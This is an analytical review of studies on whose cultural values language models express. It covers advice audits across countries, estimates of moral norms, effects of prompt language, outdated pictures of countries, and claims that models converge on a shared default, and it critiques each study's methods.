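In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) looked at advice instead of survey answers. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether a newly married woman should give up her career because her husband and both families expect it. The users came from ten countries and wrote in English or their own language, and in some versions they added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

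Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score based on the country's WVS answers from the advice's rating. On average, the advice rated 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. He reports gaps of +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey suggested. The table compares the ratings with the average gaps, which can be calculated from his published ratings and survey scores.

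| Country | Own language, country not named | English, country named | Average gap from survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | not tested | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | +0.2 |
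| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil have larger gaps than India, although Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest. India's gap is close to that of the United States. The advice may be more individualist than Americans are, but the US gap could also arise because ratings of advice and survey averages aren't on the same scale. If so, part of the +0.76 doesn't reflect culture.

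A more basic problem is that Jeripity Venkata may have mislabeled the survey questions. He uses question 71 to measure deference to authority, 75 for gender roles, 45 for attitudes to divorce and 31 for obedience. The Carnegie Mellon study lists questions 71 and 75 under trust in institutions, 45 under traditional authority and 31 under gender equality. His figures fit that list better. China has the most collectivist score possible on question 71, which makes sense if the question is about trust, because that study also found that Chinese trust in institutions was well above average. If its list is right, most of the gaps compare advice with answers to unrelated questions, and the figures for Nigeria, India and Japan mean very little.

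Comparisons between the ratings don't depend on the survey and are more informative. When Nigerian users wrote in English without mentioning Nigeria, their prompts were identical to the American ones, and the advice received almost the same rating (4.17 and 4.23). Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the rating to 3.78. Naming India in English prompts lowered it to 3.05, more than a point below the American baseline. The models therefore adapt their advice when users state their country, but the advice still strongly favoured personal choice. One rater's scores for autonomy, averaged over all the prompts, were about 4.6 out of 5 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 4.37 for Gemini.

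When the prompt named the country, using the user's own language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but this wasn't statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata interprets these results as three different ways of adapting to language. The evidence for that is weak, because neither Claude's nor Gemini's result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three models.

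### Estimating moral values in 48 countries

A model can do better on survey questions about religion without understanding what people in another country consider right and wrong. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations, and compared the estimates with survey data from 90,802 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and covered the same six moral concerns that Haslett and colleagues used. Each model predicted how the average person in a country would rate each statement from 1 to 5, answering each question ten times.

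The skew remained even though every prompt named the country in question. The models overestimated how strongly people held moral concerns in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries. Across all six concerns together, the errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

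These results don't show whether the error shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Dolan describes the three versions together, and the abstract of the preprint, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, says only that "various versions of GPT" showed the pattern. The errors could have become much smaller while keeping the same direction. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the study doesn't cover GPT-5. Liu and colleagues' results for China suggest that GPT-5 might do considerably better.

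The large gains for Jordan in the Carnegie Mellon study and the finding that errors were largest in the Middle East can both be true. A gain measures how far a model moved toward people's answers, not how close it ended up, so a model could improve more for Jordan than for Britain and still be less accurate for Jordan. The subjects also differ, and the Carnegie Mellon models are newer.

Some of the error may come from the human data. Zewail and colleagues collected most of it online, so their participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Canadians, a model that doesn't reproduce this difference will seem to underestimate Nigerians' moral concern. However, Dolan reports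 a similar pattern in a second test, which used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

### Does language work on its own?

Asking a question in Chinese or Arabic can change a model's answer. Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's values were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between languages. Researchers disagree about whether the new answers are closer to those of people who speak that language.

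Liu and colleagues report the most favourable results. They translated prompts for ten countries and eight languages, and found that translation helped in over 82% of 240 cases. Some of these prompts also named the country or gave examples of its survey results, while others did neither. Averaged over the eight models, translation helped as much as naming the country in English. The score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.837 with translation and to 0.836 with the country's name.

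Daryani and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn in *Computational Linguistics* as evidence that changing the language doesn't consistently reduce the skew. In the Carnegie Mellon study, changing only the language made three of the four models' answers slightly less like those of the people who speak it. Zewail and colleagues compared models' answers in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, with new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with language but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries, and matched WEIRD countries best.

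Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the task. Liu and colleagues asked models how people would respond, and a question in Chinese is a good clue that the people are Chinese. The Carnegie Mellon team asked models for the option that "best matches your view", so the language of the question was a weaker clue about whose view to give.

A model can also change its answer a great deal without getting closer to the answers people give. Suppose speakers of a language give an average answer of 6.5, and a model answers 8 in English and 5 in their language. Its answer moves by 3 points but is 1.5 points from theirs in both cases. Similarly, in the Carnegie Mellon results, changing the language alone moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, while the distance from people's answers changed by no more than 0.034.

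Language also doesn't reliably identify a country. Liu and colleagues found that translation worked less well for Spanish, and suggest that a Spanish prompt moves a model toward an average of many Spanish-speaking societies. English is even less reliable, as the Nigerian users in the audit of advice show.

Newer models may also benefit less from translating a prompt that already names the country. When the prompt named China, translating it into Chinese raised GPT-4's score by 0.047 but GPT-5's by only 0.003. For Germany, GPT-5 gained nothing. Haslett and colleagues found that a matching language helped their Chinese and American models about as much as a matching persona did, but they tested mostly models older than GPT-5.

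### A picture that is several years old

Even an accurate description of a country goes out of date. Daryani and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus could describe how values changed in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. When the prompt named a country but no year, each model's answers were closest, on average, to the country's latest survey. Liu and colleagues found something similar for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, at least for the countries these models already matched well.

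The result for individual countries is less reassuring, because the models' pictures of them often seem out of date. Daryani and colleagues identified the survey that best matched each model's picture of a country. On average, that survey was older than the latest one by 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. Some of this lag may be random error. Each country had only three or four surveys, so a model that placed countries at random would match the latest one about 30% of the time. Claude matched it for 36% of countries and Gemini for about 57%.

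Naming the year hardly helped. It changed the models' distance from the latest survey by less than 0.01, compared with the average country's distance of 0.40 from the centre of the map. The models usually moved countries in the right general direction over time, but this is easy because nearly all the countries have become more secular and self-expressive. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the change. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and country.

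Outdated information doesn't explain all of the remaining error. Since most countries have moved toward self-expression, a model with merely outdated information should place them too far toward survival values. Claude, GPT and Qwen instead placed countries too far toward self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12. Their defaults still seem to influence their answers after the prompt names a country. Gemini showed no such bias.

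### Why the default can stay the same

Suppose a model's default is a weighted average of the answers it would give for people from different countries:

default = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here a is the answer for one country, and w is the weight the model gives that country when the prompt doesn't name one. Real models don't literally calculate this, but the formula shows how a model's knowledge of a country can improve without changing its default answer much.

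Suppose people in one country rate the justifiability of divorce 8 out of 10, and people in another rate it 3. An old model estimates 8 for the first country and 6 for the second. When a prompt names neither country, its default answer is an average of these estimates, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, which is 7.8. Its successor uses the same weighting but correctly estimates 3 for the second country. When a prompt names that country, the error falls from 3 points to zero, but the default answer only falls to 7.5, which is still 4.5 points too high for the second country.

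Naming a country effectively gives it all the weight for that prompt. Writing the prompt in that country's language may give it slightly more weight, or raise the weight of several countries at once.

The default matters because most people probably don't name their country, though none of these studies measured how often they do. Someone who asks how to reply to an angry mother-in-law has no reason to suspect that the answer depends on the country. Even a person who knows about the skew is unlikely to state their nationality in every request.

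A company could add the user's country to the prompt automatically, based on their account or location, but a Filipino nurse in Riyadh may not want Saudi advice about her marriage, and many Saudis may not want the typical Saudi answer either. The company would also have to choose the wording. In the Carnegie Mellon study, stating the user's country barely helped GPT-5.4. Asking for a prediction instead would give users a guess about local opinion when they wanted advice.

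### When a country's name produces a stereotype

When a prompt names a country, the model draws on what its training text associates with that country. Much of that text may be decades old, or by foreigners who wrote about the country because it seemed different from their own. This could explain why Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries that models placed least accurately in Daryani and colleagues' study. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because most of these countries have plenty of text online in their own languages.

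The models don't seem to exaggerate the differences between countries in general. Daryani and colleagues measured how far apart four models place countries on the cultural map's two axes. The spread was significantly narrower than among the real countries in three of the eight cases and significantly wider in none.

Models can also treat everyone in a country as alike. Suppose 60% of people in a country think that a wife should obey her husband and 40% disagree. If a model always gives the majority's answer when the prompt names that country, it will match more people than if it always gives the minority's. It would therefore score higher on a benchmark while still misrepresenting 40% of people. The Carnegie Mellon study cites earlier research that raised related concerns, including a 2023 finding by Durmus and colleagues that prompts about particular countries can produce stereotyped justifications.

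A stereotype can also override what a user has said. The newly married woman in Jeripity Venkata's dilemma says she doesn't want to give up her career. Her nationality only indicates what other people in her country tend to think, and she has already stated her own view. If adding "I am from India" makes the model's advice more favorable to her husband's family, the advice may look better aligned with India while being worse for her.

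## Are models converging on one default that belongs to no country?

Training may be pushing every developer's models toward a shared set of default answers that matches no country's average.

The claim has two parts, and either can be true without the other. The first is that models' default answers are becoming more alike. The second is that these answers lie outside the human range, further from the nearest country than countries lie from one another. If models converged on a single country's values, only the first part would be true. If countries averaged between 2 and 8 on an open-ended scale, and half the models answered 11 while the other half answered −1, no model would match any country, but the models would still disagree with each other.

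*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research on variation in models' output and distinguishes sameness within one model from sameness between models. Two models may each answer a question the same way every time but give opposite answers, so only sameness between models is evidence of convergence.

### 106 models and ten values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* makes the most ambitious argument that models share a default outside the human range. The researchers tested 23 commercial and 83 open models on 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They placed each question in 625 invented situations, which combined four kinds of social and economic pressure at five levels each, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The human baseline was about 95,000 of the survey's respondents.

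Each answer counts toward one or more of Schwartz's ten basic values, so ten scores describe a person or a model. A country's respondents form a cloud of points in ten-dimensional space, and so do a model's answers across the situations.

To compare two clouds, the researchers used the 2-Wasserstein distance, a relative of the measure that Czolgowski and Iyasele used for a single question. It is the square root of the average squared length of the shortest moves that would turn one cloud into the other. For Gaussian clouds, which are bell-shaped in every direction, it has an exact formula:

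W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Here μ is a cloud's average, Σ is a matrix describing its size and shape, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in size and shape. With one value instead of ten, the second term is (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a country has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model has 0.8 and 0.05, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.15² = 0.1125, so the distance is about 0.34. The difference between the averages accounts for 80% of the squared distance.

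The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 91.9% of the squared distance came from the difference between averages, so it mostly reflected a shift in the models' values. The models were also less varied, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country.

The researchers call this pattern "value crystallization". They suggest that training text and human ratings both favour the most positively framed human values, and that training amplifies these values.

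### Outside the range of countries, or of people?

National averages are close together because differences between individuals mostly cancel out. The average distance between two people in the data is 0.527, more than the distance between the two most different countries.

A model is in some ways more like one person who answers repeatedly than like a nation. If a person gave exactly the same answers every time, their Wasserstein distance from their own country would combine their distance from the country's average with the full spread of answers within it. For a typical person, that distance would be roughly 0.5, so many ordinary people would fail the test that most of the models failed. It also isn't surprising that many models vary less than any nation, since a model's cloud contains only the variation in its own answers.

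Some models' values are still extreme compared with those of individuals. The researchers sorted the respondents into five groups by how similar their values were. The average of the most extreme group, about a tenth of all respondents, is 0.691 from the average of the whole sample. GPT-5 is 0.974 from the whole-sample average, but Claude Opus 4.6 is only 0.608 from it, so it is hard to argue from distance alone that Claude's values are inhuman.

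Part of the shift may come from how the scores were calculated. According to the published formulas, a person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the relevant questions, while a model's score is a sum in which some questions count negatively. The reported model scores lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers must have rescaled the sum. Any remaining difference between the two procedures could move all the models' scores in the same direction, which would look just like a shared default.

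The models also answered in invented situations, unlike the survey's respondents. The researchers found that strong pressure lowered models' scores for stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The situations therefore probably don't explain why stimulation is the strongest value for so many models, but they may have affected other values.

### How close are the models to each other?

For each representative model, the paper also gives a simpler measure, the straight-line distance between the model's average and the average of all the respondents. This makes it possible to check whether the models are close together, but it doesn't show how far each model is from its nearest country. The table lists the commercial models and four Qwen models, with each model's two strongest values.

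| Model | Distance from the human average | Strongest values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.138 | Stimulation, hedonism |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | Stimulation, hedonism |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.066 | Stimulation, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement |
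| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.696 | Achievement, benevolence |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.750 | Achievement, benevolence |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | Self-direction, achievement |
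| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | Self-direction, stimulation |

The GPT models, DeepSeek and Kimi look fairly similar. The Claude models and ByteDance's Doubao are much closer to the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much further from it, and its strongest value is universalism, or concern for all people and for nature.

These numbers show that the commercial models haven't all converged. Two points that are 1.505 and 0.608 from the human average must be at least 0.897 apart, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly twice as far apart as the two most different countries. By the same reasoning, at least 13 of the 66 pairs of commercial models in the table are further apart than any two countries. The true number is probably higher, since models at the same distance from the human average can lie in different directions.

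Models' distance from the human average shrinks with some new versions and grows with others. Among the full-sized GPT models, it fell from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, rose with GPT-4.1 and fell again with GPT-5. Qwen3-8B was closer to the human average than Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-4B was further away than Qwen2.5-3B.

### Why the models look like one cluster

The impression of a single tight cluster comes partly from the researchers' UMAP plots, which show many-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort the distances between groups and how dense they look.

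The GPT models show how misleading distances in the picture can be. Of the five for which *Do LLMs Have Values?* gives both distances, GPT-4o is the closest to the human average in ten dimensions (0.952) but the furthest from the human centre in the picture (5.275). GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and GPT-5.2 are almost equally far from the centre in the picture (4.818 and 4.834), but this doesn't mean that nothing changed in between, or that GPT-2 had a developed set of values. The Wasserstein distances don't have this problem, because the researchers calculated them in all ten dimensions.

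In the pictures, a model's cloud also seems to become denser from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and from the first Qwen to Qwen3, according to the researchers. A denser cloud means that the model varies less, which post-training can also cause. It doesn't show that GPT and Qwen models have moved toward one another.

One study compared 106 models but didn't report how the distances between them vary with release date. The researchers could probably calculate this from the data they have. If models are converging, the average distance between different developers' models should be smaller among 2025 releases than among 2023 releases.

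They do offer a theory of why models should converge. A model can memorize only about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, far too little to store its training text, so it must keep general patterns and discard details. They argue that values are among these patterns, and that larger models therefore have more concentrated values. But this doesn't explain why models from different developers would end up with the same values. It also fits their figures poorly, because the representative open models, most of them small, had a lower average dispersion in the picture (0.110) than the commercial ones (0.159).

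### Do more capable models have more similar preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide more direct evidence of how much models differ from one another. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

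They then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that shows how much the model values it. Because a model doesn't always make the same choice, they gave each utility an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a difference into a probability. If the two averages are equal, each outcome has a 50% chance. If x's average is higher by one unit and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

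Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they call "utility convergence". If the trend continues, models should agree more as they become more capable, even if their developers don't coordinate.

Some of the increase could come from steadier answers. Larger models were more decisive and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. The probability of such a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Noise lowers the measured agreement between two models, just as it lowers a model's measured alignment with a country. If the stable preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8, two small models with a self-consistency of 0.4 will have an observed correlation of 0.32, and two larger ones with a self-consistency of 0.9 will have one of 0.72. The larger models will seem to have converged even though their underlying preferences are no more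 alike. Fitting each utility to many choices should remove some of this noise, so steadier answers may not explain the whole increase.

The outcomes being compared also differ from what questions about culture usually cover. Two models may agree that a gift is better than a loss because nearly everybody would, and more capable models may just make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons. Forcing a choice between A and B is another problem, since Khan and colleagues found that an apparent preference in GPT-4o could disappear when they added a neutral option.

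Even if the convergence is real, it shows only that models are coming to share a default, not that the default belongs to no country. Comparing models with each other doesn't measure how far their preferences are from those of people in Sweden or Jordan. A newer model also isn't necessarily more capable, because developers still release small models.

### Shared advice and shared metaphors

Models from different developers also resemble one another when they make choices for users. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship and advice for men and women. GPT-4o had labelled each option with the value behind it, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers sorted these labels into four broad values and counted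 how often the models chose each value over the others.

All three models chose benevolence and connection least often, and preferred exploration and growth to it. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the result doesn't come mainly from models picking the first option. The models' choices are good evidence that an American and a Chinese developer can produce models with similar priorities, as Haslett and colleagues found with survey questions.

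But Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with people's. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may often have good reasons to end it. If most human advisers would also tell them to end it, a low score for connection reflects the dilemmas more than the models. The study also compares only three models at one date, so it can't show whether their priorities used to differ more.

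A dispute about creative writing shows why a human comparison matters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" and collected 50 responses from each. They reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers, and took this as a sign that models are converging on the same ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two-dimensional picture of the responses captured only 25 to 41% of their variation, depending on the topic and the method, and clustering in more dimensions found more than two groups. A language model labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, and the rest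 were varied. In responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

So the two clusters were a poor description, but the models did favour one metaphor heavily. We can't tell whether people would do the same, because neither team asked them for metaphors. If nine out of ten people would also write about a river, the models' agreement is little evidence of lost diversity.

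Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still exceeded the similarity score of 0.8 that the earlier study treated as a sign of convergence. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

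When models agree about values, researchers should also compare the spread between models with the spread between people or countries on the same question. If all models answer that taking a bribe is never justifiable, that is weak evidence of a default specific to models, because most people give the same answer.

### One model in many languages

A single model can also reduce cultural variation if it gives similar answers to people whose societies disagree. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026). They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about whether acts such as divorce, tax fraud and political violence are justifiable.

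The model answered each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used in a country. The researchers then weighted the languages by their share of the questionnaires, so the answers for Kenya were 86% English and 14% Swahili. They measured how far apart two countries were as follows:

distance = √(average of (a_i − b_i)²)

Here a_i and b_i are the two countries' average answers to question i. The researchers calculated this distance from people's answers and from the model's, then compared the two. Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and people in another rate it 3, while the model answers 8 in the first country's language and 7 in the second's. The distance on that question is 5 for people and 1 for the model.

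GPT-4o-mini's answers varied between languages. But the distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world tended to shrink, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Random variation in the answers would normally make countries look further apart, so it can't explain the shrinking.

Shared languages explain some of the similarity. The model gives almost the same answers for Argentina and Spain because the prompts for both are almost entirely in Spanish, and its answers for Kenya are mostly its English ones. The method therefore automatically reduces some differences between Western and other countries. But users in those countries would also get these similar answers if they didn't say where they lived.

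The loss of variation depended on the subject:

- **Rule-breaking:** on bribery, tax fraud, fare-dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the acts in nearly every language, and was stricter than people in most countries.
- **Personal morality:** on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed near the range of WEIRD countries. Most of the shrinking between the West and the rest came from these questions.
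- **Social order:** on suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, it was more accepting than people outside the WEIRD group, with no consistent shift for WEIRD countries.
- **Political violence:** its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about personal morality. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but they also report that its answers cluster near WEIRD values, which are more accepting in the survey. The second account implies that the model was usually more permissive than people outside the West, and it fits the rest of the results better.

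The result for political violence comes from one question, and translators may have made it sound more serious in some languages than in others. The result still counts against the idea that every subject has one fixed default. The study also covers only one model, from 2024, so it can't show whether newer models preserve more of the differences between societies.

### Is a default outside every country still Western?

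A default can belong to no country and still be Western in direction. Suppose the world average on some axis is 0 and the average of Western countries is 2. A model at 3 is outside the Western range, but it is much closer to the West than to the rest of the world. A model at −3 is far from the West in the opposite direction.

Researchers could measure this with the angle between two arrows, one from the world average to the Western average and the other from the world average to the model:

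cos θ = (m · w) / (‖m‖ × ‖w‖)

Here m is the arrow to the model and w is the arrow to the West. A result of 1 means the model differs from the world in exactly the same direction as Western countries do, regardless of how large the difference is. A result near 0 means the model's difference from the world is nearly unrelated to the West's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* doesn't report this figure, but its data should be enough to calculate it.

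The Economist found almost all of the 25 models it tested in the secular and self-expressive region of the cultural map, some of them further in that direction than Sweden. The models may match no country exactly, but their default is closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

The results for the ten Schwartz values are less clear. Nine of the 12 commercial models were closest to the most extreme of the five groups of people, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This group is most common in South America and Eastern Europe, not in Western Europe or the United States. If the result is right, the models' default may be a combination of values not typical of any rich Western society.

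There are good reasons to be cautious about this, however. Six of the nine models are from OpenAI, so they are not nine independent cases. Language models also assigned the questions to the values they measure, and some of the assignments are unconvincing. For two small models, every figure for the value "power" is close to a multiple of one sixth, as it would be if only two four-option questions measured it. A model's answers to a few questions could therefore determine which group it seems to resemble.

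The answer may also differ by subject within a single model. GPT-4o-mini was stricter about bribery and fare-dodging than people in almost any country, but its answers on divorce and homosexuality stayed near the Western range even when it answered in other languages. A person in Morocco who asked it for advice could get answers that are stricter than local opinion on bribery and more Western than local opinion on divorce.
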